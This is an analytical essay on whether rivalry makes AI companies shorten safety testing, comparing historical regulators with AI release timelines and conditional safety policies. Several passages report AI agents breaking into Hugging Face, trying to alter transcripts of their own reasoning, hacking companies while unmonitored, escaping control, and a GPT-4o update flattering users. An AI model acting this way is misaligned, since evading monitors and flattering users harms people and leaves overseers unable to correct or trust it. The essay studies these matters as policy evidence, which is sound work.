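A regulator with the power to refuse seems to have mattered most, but only when it also knew what was happening. The NIH could take away scientists' funding. It suspended some of Harvard biologist Charles Thomas's grants for five months over what proved to be a paperwork problem, and in 1981 it ended several grants to Martin Cline, a doctor who had secretly given two patients altered genes. But it took no further action against UCSF for its violation. The head of the NIH office that oversaw the rules first heard about the violation from a reporter. The NIH's deputy director had known since March, but he and UCSF's department head had agreed not to make a formal disclosure.

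A rule that covers everyone also removes much of the reason to cheat. Under the FDA's standard, Pfizer could wait for its second month of data knowing that Moderna had to do the same. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms slow down if they believe their rivals will, and a regulator can make that belief much easier to hold than a promise can. Russia, which was outside the FDA's reach, approved a vaccine early, but the FDA did not lower its standard in response.

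Strong managers are a less reliable restraint because they can leave. SUBSAFE avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on one person. Rickover's office has kept its safety record since he left in 1982, partly because his successors have had fixed eight-year terms and the same two lines of authority.

### Did these fields simply have better tests?

One objection to applying these cases to AI is that vaccines and submarines had mature safety tests, so regulators knew what to measure and what result to demand. In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (2020), Krause and Gruber, two senior FDA scientists, could defend a specific length of follow-up because decades of experience showed when side effects usually appear. Nobody has comparable experience to show how long a new AI model should be monitored or which of its many possible uses to test. A regulator that could refuse a release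 might therefore not know when to do so.

The objection is strongest for vaccines but weaker for submarines, because nobody had mature tests for naval reactors when Rickover started. His programme built a full-size reactor on land in Idaho and ran it before *Nautilus* went to sea. The navy also introduced SUBSAFE long before it had settled the details. It changed the safety criteria 37 times in the first 11 years, according to navy testimony published by SpaceRef. In both cases, restraint came first and led people to develop better tests.

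The insulin race shows what can go wrong when rules come before good evidence. The NIH's rules slowed careful scientists, delayed a safer plasmid and guarded against a danger that proved small. But the NIH was able to relax them as evidence accumulated. Cook-Deegan thinks passing a law in 1977 would have been a serious mistake, because a law would have been much harder to change.

A regulator can also require some safety steps without knowing exactly how dangerous a technology is. It can demand secure laboratories, prompt reports of accidents or a fixed waiting period, and check whether a developer has complied. These steps are available for AI now, although containment is harder for software that anyone can copy. But they don't show whether a particular model is safe to release, a judgment the FDA could make about a vaccine with reasonable confidence.

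## Testing time before AI releases

American AI companies don't need a regulator's approval to release a model, so each one decides how long to test. Companies usually run sets of test questions, ask experts to try to make the model misbehave (*red-teaming*), give some outside groups early access, and publish the results in a report called a system card or model card. If competition makes developers cut safety, these steps should get shorter or less thorough when a rival is close.

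| Release | Rival's position | Safety step at issue | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot, 7 February 2023 | Google dominated search | Fixing known faults before launch | Rivalry |
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Google and Anthropic were preparing chatbots | About six months of testing | OpenAI kept the step |
| Bard, 21 March 2023 | ChatGPT and Bing were already public | Reviewers' advice not to launch | Rivalry |
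| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Google's annual conference opened on 14 May | Time for tests of dangerous capabilities | Rivalry |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | OpenAI was releasing models quickly | Safety report, three weeks late | Habit, perhaps shaped by rivalry |
| o3, 16 April 2025 | DeepSeek and Google had strong new models | Days for some testers instead of months | Rivalry and a change of product plan |
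| Grok 4, 9 July 2025 | xAI was trying to catch up | Safety report, six weeks late | Habit |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No public model was known to match it at hacking | Restricted access | Anthropic kept the step |

### Bing and Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, saw a chance to win customers from Google's search engine, and Google feared losing them. In an internal email that The New York Times described in April 2023, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment "about things that can be fixed later". Schillace expected the company that launched first to win in the long run, and thought a difference of a few weeks might decide the winner.

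The email is strong evidence for the second of the five links, the belief that delay is costly, but it did not cancel any particular test. Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a limited group on 7 February 2023. Within days, users were posting threats and declarations of love that it had produced in long conversations, and on 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions. The company said it had not fully expected people to use the chatbot for social entertainment, but a user in India had complained about its rude replies on Microsoft's support forum the previous November, during an earlier trial. Schillace's email recommended launching with a known fault and repairing it later, so rivalry is the better explanation than ignorance of the hazard.

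Google had built a chatbot called LaMDA by 2021 but kept it from the general public. In March 2023, according to the same newspaper, two employees who reviewed AI products recommended against launching its successor, Bard, and their director, Jen Gennai, edited their assessment before senior managers saw it. Gennai said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks. Google launched Bard on 21 March, calling it a limited experiment.

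Google's habits as an organisation can't explain this change, because it had been cautious for two years and stopped within four months of ChatGPT's release. But Google may have waited partly to protect its search advertising and reputation. If so, ChatGPT removed a commercial reason for delay that had happened to keep the public safer.

### The six months before GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about six months of testing and adjustment. Some of this work also made the model more useful, so the delay was only partly a sacrifice for safety. Still, OpenAI took this time while Google and Anthropic were preparing their own chatbots.

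OpenAI rushed the release of ChatGPT. The New York Times reported that managers ordered the release in mid-November 2022 because they worried that a rival would launch a chatbot first, and that staff had it ready 13 days later. Rushing ChatGPT was less risky because developers had been using similar models for months. OpenAI therefore seems to have cut testing time where it thought the danger was small, as a sensible company facing competition would.

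According to GPT-4's system card, OpenAI asked forecasters how the release might affect competition among AI developers. They thought that waiting another six months would make rivals speed up less. OpenAI kept the testing it had planned but released the model without the extra delay, which would have helped only if other developers responded to it.

Microsoft did skip one safety review in this period. In 2022 it tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the approval of a safety board that it ran jointly with OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made this public in 2024. Microsoft first denied it, then confirmed it. No published document explains why Microsoft skipped the review, so an oversight is as plausible as haste.

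Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has produced better evidence about the company's origins than about its tests. In a May 2015 email, Sam Altman told Musk that if people were going to develop AI anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google's lead was a clear threat trigger, but the email cannot show why a test became shorter nine years later.

### GPT-4o and Google's conference

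OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, whose date Google had announced months earlier. As a rough guess, OpenAI had a 30% chance of picking that day if it was timing the launch around the conference, and a 1 in 40 chance if it was choosing among the working days of two months for some other reason. The date is therefore about 12 times as likely if OpenAI was responding to the conference, which is about 11 decibels of evidence.

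The launch also left less time for testing. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had about a week to test GPT-4o for dangerous capabilities, and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before it knew the results. One person told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. Both accounts could be accurate if staff completed every test by working very long hours.

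The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that Altman brought the launch forward after learning of Google's plans and compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. Much of the allegation matches earlier press reports, so the complaint may add little independent evidence unless the court obtains OpenAI's original test plan.

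The first four links are therefore reasonably well supported, at least if a rushed test counts as a reduced safety step. The fifth is harder to support. The Wall Street Journal reported that a later analysis found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standard allowed, but OpenAI's published system card rated the model as acceptable. The harm alleged in the lawsuit is different. Testers had noticed signs that users might become emotionally attached to the model, and the system card recommended studying this for longer. A few more weeks of the planned tests might not have been long enough to reveal it.

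The smallest change that would have removed the pressure is a Google conference held a month later. OpenAI would then probably have launched later too, and its testers would have had more than a week. Whether they could have stopped the launch is less certain, because managers planned a party before seeing the results and so evidently expected the model to pass.

### From months to days

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that staff and outside groups now had days for evaluations that had once taken weeks or months. Some testers had less than a week to test o3, a new reasoning model. The sources blamed competitive pressure. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said that automated tests had made testing more efficient.

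The eight people are good witnesses to how long they had, because they were describing their own work, but they are less reliable on why they had that long, since most testers don't set launch dates. Altman is a better source for the reason. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model, he wrote publicly that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". He was not answering a complaint about safety, so the statement is unlikely to be an excuse.

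OpenAI's plans for o3, however, had changed for a reason other than competition. In February Altman said that OpenAI would build o3 into GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. On 4 April he reversed this, partly because combining the systems had proved harder than expected, and promised o3 within a couple of weeks. A company that revives a product at short notice will have little time to test the final version, whatever its rivals are doing. Rivalry explains why OpenAI wanted to release something before GPT-5, but the failed plan to combine the systems helps explain why there was so little time for testing.

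Comparisons with GPT-4 also exaggerate the fall in testing time. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a wiki page, compares more than six months for GPT-4 with less than a week for o3 and calls this a reduction of over 95%. The first figure covers OpenAI's whole period of testing and adjustment, while the second is the time some testers had with one version. OpenAI had shown an earlier version of o3 in December 2024 and invited outside safety researchers to apply for access. Tests on an earlier version are useful, but they can miss faults that later training introduces. The true reduction is probably large, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate it.

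In a later episode, OpenAI hurried without any documented loss of testing. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. Two weeks later Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, postponing work on advertising and other products so that more people could improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The rival's launch, the memo and the change of resources came in quick succession, so the first three links are very well supported. But the postponed projects were commercial, and there is no public record of OpenAI dropping a safety test.

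### Late safety reports at Google and xAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It published a short one about three weeks later, then more detail. Sixty British politicians later accused Google of breaking an international promise. Google said the first release was experimental and that it had tested the model internally. OpenAI gave a similar reason for publishing no safety report on GPT-4.1 that April, saying it was not a frontier model.

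xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card on 20 August. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the delay, but they worked for competitors. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI had also missed its own deadline in May for a finished safety policy.

A developer that publishes a report late may still have run the tests. If Google and xAI had run them, writing up the results would have taken little time compared with training a model, and people not involved in the training could have done it. Low priority is therefore a more likely explanation for the delays than haste, as with the missing fire team before the Apollo 1 fire. xAI's missed deadline supports this, because it was not tied to any launch. The evidence for Google is more mixed, because it had published reports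 with earlier Gemini models and fell behind only when it began releasing models faster.

The reports still matter for safety because outsiders can't object to a weak test they don't know about. The delay probably wasn't harmful by itself in either case, but it removed a check when it could have affected the decision.

### Two releases that companies held back

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair software before attackers had a similar tool. The UK AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete a simulated network intrusion from start to finish (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026, *The Oracle's Gambit*). Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser before any public release of the model.

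Landolt and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain why giving defenders early access to an AI tool can work better than giving it to everyone at once. An attacker has to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, and then ship it and wait for people to install it. If each step has a 50% chance of succeeding in a given week, except shipping, which always takes one week, the attacker needs four weeks on average and the defender seven. If a better AI model raises the chance to 100% per step for both, the attacker needs two weeks and the defender four, so the attacker still finishes first. But if only the defender has the better AI model and the attacker's chance stays at 50% per step, both need about four weeks. An attacker with a 10% chance per step would need 20.

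The calculation supports Anthropic's choice, but it doesn't show that competition rewards such choices. Landolt and colleagues assume that the laboratory weighs the defenders' welfare against the cost of delay. Their model has one laboratory, so a rival can affect the result only by making delay more costly. They also took their estimates of what AI models can do from a panel of language models.

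Anthropic may have had other reasons to restrict access, such as the cost of running a large model for millions of people or the risk that competitors would copy its abilities. It also appeared to be ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer that knows it is far ahead chooses more safety, so this case fits both the theory that competition matters and the theory that Anthropic has careful habits. A harder test would be whether Anthropic restricts a dangerous model after a rival has released an equally capable one.

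In a more demanding case that autumn, OpenAI shelved the launch of its Astra model after the model failed the company's own safety tests, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. OpenAI had close rivals by then, and cancelling a launch at the last moment is embarrassing, so this is good evidence that its tests could still stop a release. Outside pressure may also have contributed, since public anger over OpenAI's escaped agents could have made stopping easier.

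Holding back a release also doesn't protect anyone from a model the company is already running. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, as saying that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off when its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic's models hacked three companies while running without the monitoring Anthropic uses on public versions. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview records a 24-hour review before employees could use an early version widely. Counting the weeks before a public launch would miss how companies test and safeguard the models they run internally.

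### David Robinson's testimony

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic. Robinson had led the work on safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and so had an unusually good view of how the company tests its models. In the essay, which Constantin quotes, Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and is "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed".

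Robinson has no obvious interest in giving this account. The Chinese-language article *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (爱范儿, 2026) reports that Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its policy on testing for dangerous capabilities, so the criticism reflects on Robinson's own work. The article also quotes people online who want anyone leaving an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose their shares. Disclosure would be useful because wealth makes it easier to resign, but a person who still holds shares has a financial reason to keep quiet.

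Robinson's testimony is credible evidence that OpenAI was less careful than it should have been, but it is less clear about the cause. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays a passage in which Robinson blames trial and error, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures". This suggests that the cause was the organisation's habits. Someone who thought rivals were the main problem would probably have stressed them more, so as a rough guess the quoted passages favour habit over rivalry by 2 to 1, or 3 decibels. The rush from one launch to the next fits both explanations.

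OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The reply gives no testing times, so it does little to answer the charge that launches leave too little time for care. The cancelled Astra launch is a better answer, because OpenAI gave something up by cancelling it. Who does the testing is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Financial Times described the team responsible for catastrophic risks as disbanded in July, whereas OpenAI says that the team remains.

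OpenAI has long defended trial and error as a safety policy. In a 2025 statement quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company argued that developers can best make their next system safe by learning from the one people already use. It contrasted this approach with its caution over GPT-2, a much weaker model that it released in stages over nine months in 2019. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting that history. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought the statement inclined the company to release models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

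If OpenAI's policy of releasing early is sincere, then it chose short testing and rivals did not force it to. Other evidence also suggests that its leaders simply gave safety work a low priority. According to Tech Brew's summary, a New Yorker investigation found that OpenAI promised a safety team a fifth of its computing power but gave it about 1% to 2%. Altman told the magazine that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff".

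But OpenAI's habits were different when it had fewer close rivals. It spent nine months on GPT-2's release and six on GPT-4's, then about a week testing GPT-4o for dangerous capabilities. Rivalry may have gradually changed what the company considered normal, as years of production pressure did at NASA before the Challenger launch. OpenAI's revenue also grew and many of its safety researchers left during this period, and these changes could have had the same effect.

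### The figure of 40% to 60%

EA Crux Project's *Racing Dynamics*, from the same wiki that compared o3 with GPT-4, quotes the RAND research institute as estimating that competitive pressure "has shortened safety evaluation timelines by 40-60%" at major AI laboratories since 2023. The figure would be useful if it were genuine, but searches find it only on the wiki and on pages that copied it.

The trail does not lead to a RAND document that contains the figure. One report along the trail, RAND (2019), comes from *Extending Russia*, a RAND project for the US Army, and cannot be the source because it appeared four years before the period the figure describes. RAND also published *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which analyses competition in AI with a game-theoretic model. Such a model could predict that developers would cut testing,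 but it would not measure whether they had.

The figure is also inconsistent with the evidence it supposedly confirms. The wiki's own table lists reductions of 68% to 87% in four kinds of safety work since ChatGPT's launch, all above the range attributed to RAND. It also gives the fall from 12–16 weeks to 4–6 weeks as a 68–70% reduction, when it is roughly 65%. The table cites an "existing knowledge base page" as the source of its numbers.

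Unless someone finds the original source, the figure should not count as evidence. A reader who saw it on several websites might mistake one unsupported sentence for several pieces of evidence that competition makes developers cut safety. The real cases suggest that some tests became much shorter, but they don't give an industry average.

### Could testing become shorter without becoming weaker?

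OpenAI defended its shorter tests by saying that automation had made them more efficient. This is plausible for tests that consist of known questions, because a company can run 10,000 questions on many computers at once and finish in an hour instead of a month without losing anything. If most of the old testing time went on such tests, a shorter period could be just as safe.

Searching for unknown faults is different from running known tests. A person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Suppose a team has an even chance of finding a fault within 60 days, and its chance of finding it is the same each day until it does. In one week it has only an 8% chance. Automation that made the search nine times as fast would raise this to 52%, as would nine times as many testers working independently. So automation can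 make up for lost time only if it speeds up the search for new faults as much as it speeds up the known tests.

There is some evidence that AI can help find faults in models. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that when researchers planted a fault in a model, an AI agent found it in 13% of attempts, and that combining many parallel attempts raised the figure to 42%. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but some of the problems they have to find have also become harder. Chan said that the AI tools investigators used to review the records of misbehaving agents were "super, super unreliable", and Sam Manning, another GovAI researcher, said that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to modify the transcripts of their own reasoning.

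An April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how automated results can mislead. The update did well in trials with users and in OpenAI's standard evaluations, which included no test for flattery, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and withdrew it within days because it flattered users excessively. More testing time would not have helped much here, since the testers had already raised their concern. OpenAI later said it should have paid more attention to them.

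Some steps also take time that more computers cannot shorten. Emotional dependence on a chatbot, for example, develops over weeks, as side effects of a vaccine do. Developers also need time to repair faults and check that the repairs have not caused new ones. A company has no time to do this if it releases the model the day after its automated tests finish.

A company could compare shorter tests with longer ones directly by planting the same faults in several models, then giving half of the models to a team using the old process and half to a team using the new one. If the team using the new process finds as many faults in a week as the other team finds in two months, the company has shortened its testing without weakening it. The company could run this experiment without revealing anything about an unreleased product. OpenAI has not published such a comparison for the change that the Financial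 Times described.

### Records that would decide the matter

The companies almost certainly have the records needed to choose between the explanations. The most useful records have dates that nobody can change after a launch.

| Record | What would favour rivalry | What would favour another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan from before the rival's announcement | Managers shortened it soon after the announcement | It was always short, or managers shortened it earlier |
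| Messages about the launch date | They mention a rival's product or event | They mention investors, a partner or a failed product plan |
| Test logs for releases with no close competitor | Those tests ran for longer | Those tests were just as short |
| Minutes of the decision to launch | Managers accepted an unfinished test to avoid coming second | Managers thought the test was useless, or automation had replaced it |
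| Faults that appeared after release | A cancelled test would have found them | Nobody had planned a test that could find them |

The final row matters most for the fifth link. A company could list every serious fault found in the first three months after a release, run the tests it had originally planned, and count how many of those faults the tests detect. If they detect none, losing the testing time made the company less careful but did not make this product less safe.

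Outsiders are most likely to see such records through lawsuits, as happened with the Ford Pinto. In the Raine case, the original test plan for GPT-4o would show whether OpenAI had planned months of evaluation, and the date of any change would show whether Google's conference came first. For the cancelled Astra launch, the minutes would show whether anyone argued for release because of a rival and, if so, why they were overruled.

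## AI safety promises that depend on rivals

Most of the leading AI companies have published policies on how they will handle dangerous models. Several of these policies contain commitments that can lapse if rivals do not match them. These commitments are useful evidence because they have dates and exact wording, and because each company wrote down in advance how competition might affect its safeguards. Decisions about testing before a release rarely leave such a clear public record.

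### What the companies promised

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that thirteen organisations had published safety policies for advanced AI by October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) judged a model's risk partly against what people could already get elsewhere. Microsoft and Amazon worded this comparison vaguely, while the other four were more specific. Anthropic has changed its terms twice.

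| Policy | When rivals matter | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe | Loosen its own restrictions | Consult governments first |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
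| Meta, February 2025 | The same harm could happen without Meta's model | Treat the model as below its "critical" threshold | Meta does not explain how it applies the test |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer has a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own safeguards | Confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |
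| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with similar capabilities have weaker security | Lower its recommended security level | Judge that higher security would bring little benefit |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic has no clear lead, and some close competitors lack strong safety measures | Continue without the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry | Keep a smaller set of promises that do not depend on rivals |

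OpenAI accepted the strictest conditions, but critics still objected to the clause when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, partly by considering the risk that other companies' models already pose. The duty to announce a change appears only in the separate clause about rivals, so it might not apply to these ordinary decisions.

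Google DeepMind moved partly in the opposite direction. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line seven months later, when competition was at least as intense. It still says its security recommendations will be of limited use unless the whole field follows them.

Under Meta's test, if Meta and a competitor released equally dangerous models in the same week, each could truthfully say that the harm would have happened without its own model. Levy identified such cases, in which either of two causes would have been enough, as an exception for counterfactuals. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who develops cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have caused it. Removing any one mine would not have prevented the cancer, but some courts would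 hold all five liable.

### The marginal-risk argument

*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to the risk that already exists. Suppose anyone can download a model that helps people make biological weapons. If a second company spends months blocking the same information in an equally capable model, it may protect hardly anyone and may lose customers to less careful competitors. It then seems reasonable for the company to spend that time on something more useful.

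But the argument depends on conditions that often don't hold. Williams and colleagues point out that an attacker must know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Accidents are different because a chatbot that gives bad medical advice does more harm as more people use it, whatever other chatbots do. For loss of control, releasing a second model roughly doubles the total risk if each model independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster.

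Other industries also compare risks, but usually to set a minimum level of safety. One principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

Measuring safety against rivals can also lower the standard step by step. Suppose that companies A, B and C each block 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, until C cuts costs and blocks only 90. A and B follow a rule like OpenAI's, which lets a company weaken its safeguards if it still blocks at least one more request in 100 than its weakest rival. If A and B measure C's safeguards correctly, both fall to 91 and the decline stops. But companies keep many details of their safeguards private. If each company underestimates its rivals'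 safeguards by five requests in 100, and C adopts the same rule, they can keep dropping below one another and the decline continues.

| Step | A blocks | B blocks | C blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| C cuts costs | 99 | 99 | 90 |
| A thinks C blocks 85, and falls to 86 | 86 | 99 | 90 |
| B thinks A blocks 81, and falls to 82 | 86 | 82 | 90 |
| C thinks B blocks 77, and falls to 78 | 86 | 82 | 78 |

After another round, the figures are 74, 70 and 66, so C now lets through 34 dangerous requests in 100 instead of one. At every step, the company making the cut believes it is more careful than its weakest rival. OpenAI's duty to confirm the facts is meant to prevent such mistakes, but Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably measure their own safeguards, let alone anyone else's.

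Accurate measurements would not remove the problem entirely. Each of the three companies might consider a 10% rise in total risk too small to matter. If each then made three safety cuts that each raised total risk by 10%, the total would become about 2.4 times as high (1.1⁹).

Conditional promises can also encourage safety, because a developer that promises to match any careful competitor gives that competitor a reason to stay careful, provided that each can check what the other is doing.

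### Why Anthropic revised its policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The clause about rivals was an exception to this commitment. On 24 February 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made dependence on rivals the normal case. Anthropic turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still makes some promises whatever its competitors do, such as keeping at least its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

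An appendix to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes two situations in which Anthropic would delay a highly capable model until it was safe enough. In the first, Anthropic is clearly ahead and has good evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Neither applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when competition is most likely to make a developer cut safety. In April, Anthropic made explicit that it remains free to pause in any situation, but this does not commit it to pausing. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still has an appendix on competitors.

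Anthropic said it made the change because of a collective-action problem. It argued that if one careful developer paused and the others did not, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". So no particular launch by a competitor prompted the revision, whereas OpenAI probably timed the launch of GPT-4o around Google's conference.

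Anthropic (2026) gave several other reasons in its announcement of the new policy. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and American politics had moved towards competitiveness and away from safety. Some safeguards it would need at higher levels might also be impossible for a single company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

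The timing supports this last reason. Anthropic's policy history (Anthropic, 2026) shows that on 10 February, two weeks before the revision, the company wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The requirements at that threshold were manageable, and Anthropic had already published a report much like the one it would have needed, but the harder requirements were evidently getting closer. Anthropic had also narrowed a promise in May 2025, eight days before first applying its security standard to a model, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers. It said insider theft was not an important part of the dangers in question.

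As a rough guess, a revision at this point is three times as likely if the main reason was that the promise was becoming hard to keep as if the main reason was rivalry, which is about 5 decibels of evidence. Anthropic had already had close rivals for years. It also wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

However, the two explanations overlap. Without any rivals, Anthropic still could not have met the highest security standard alone, but it could have kept its promise by pausing, and nobody would have overtaken it. The difficulty of the safeguards therefore explains why Anthropic would soon have had to pause to keep its promise, and rivalry is a good explanation for why it refused. Investors may also have been a reason, since they would dislike a long pause even at a company with no competitors, and Anthropic sold shares to the public nine months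 later. Zarkesh attributed the change to competitive pressure, which was probably part of the cause.

The first two of the five links are well supported, because Anthropic had rivals and wrote that pausing alone could be harmful. There is less evidence for the fourth, because Anthropic withdrew a promise of future delays, but there is no public record that the revision itself cancelled a test or safeguard already in use. The revision also added public risk reports every three to six months and, for some models, outside reviews of those reports. Withdrawing the promise will have a practical effect only if Anthropic continues developing a model that the old policy would have stopped.

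### The calls to slow down

Conditional commitments could make companies afraid to slow down first but willing to slow down together. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. The statement shows that belief in this pressure was common, but because everyone signed the same text, the signatures are not 1,171 separate pieces of evidence that the belief was true.

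In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, then gave a similar warning.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few days later. Martin, a national security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, recounts in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that within 24 hours the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with the call to slow down. Martin thinks each company sees the situation as a prisoner's dilemma and will not slow down without some assurance that its rivals won't take advantage.

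Amodei cited both AI's faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face as reasons for the call. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with governments such as China's. The first was the only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others.

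Coxon's resignation may have hastened the essay by embarrassing Anthropic. It cannot be the origin of the idea, because it came after Anthropic employees signed the July statement and after the attack on Hugging Face.

On 30 November Amodei announced a six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model. The same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported that they wanted to measure ability by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text, as Pachocki had suggested.

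Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model that has already learned to predict text improves by trial and error. Models could then become more dangerous while their perplexity stayed within the limit.

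The exchange shows why an agreement is difficult even when both companies say they want one. Each has an interest in a measure that restricts its rival more than itself. But Kaplan's technical objection would be just as strong if Anthropic had no such interest, so it is weak evidence about the company's motives. Publishing the figures is slightly better evidence that Anthropic is sincere.

### Are the calls self-interested?

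Leading companies could profit from a slowdown. They would spend less on training, keep their lead for longer and perhaps get rules that smaller competitors would find hard to follow. When Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares, Albergotti (2026) suggested in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that an expensive race to build the biggest models might not be the best sales pitch.

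Cheaper Chinese models make the commercial motive stronger. A company that spends billions of dollars to stay slightly ahead will struggle to recover the money if customers can soon buy something nearly as good for much less. But a slowdown that applied only to American companies would make that problem worse. If they advanced at half speed for a year while Chinese developers kept their pace, the American companies would lose six months of their lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A self-interested leading company should therefore want limits on Chinese companies as well.

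| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Each company wants to slow down but fears doing so alone | Companies ask for binding rules and checks on one another, but take only small steps alone | Amodei asks for laws, and Anthropic's own steps are small |
| The danger became clearer | The calls follow new incidents, and companies change their own research too | The calls followed the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic delayed a training run |
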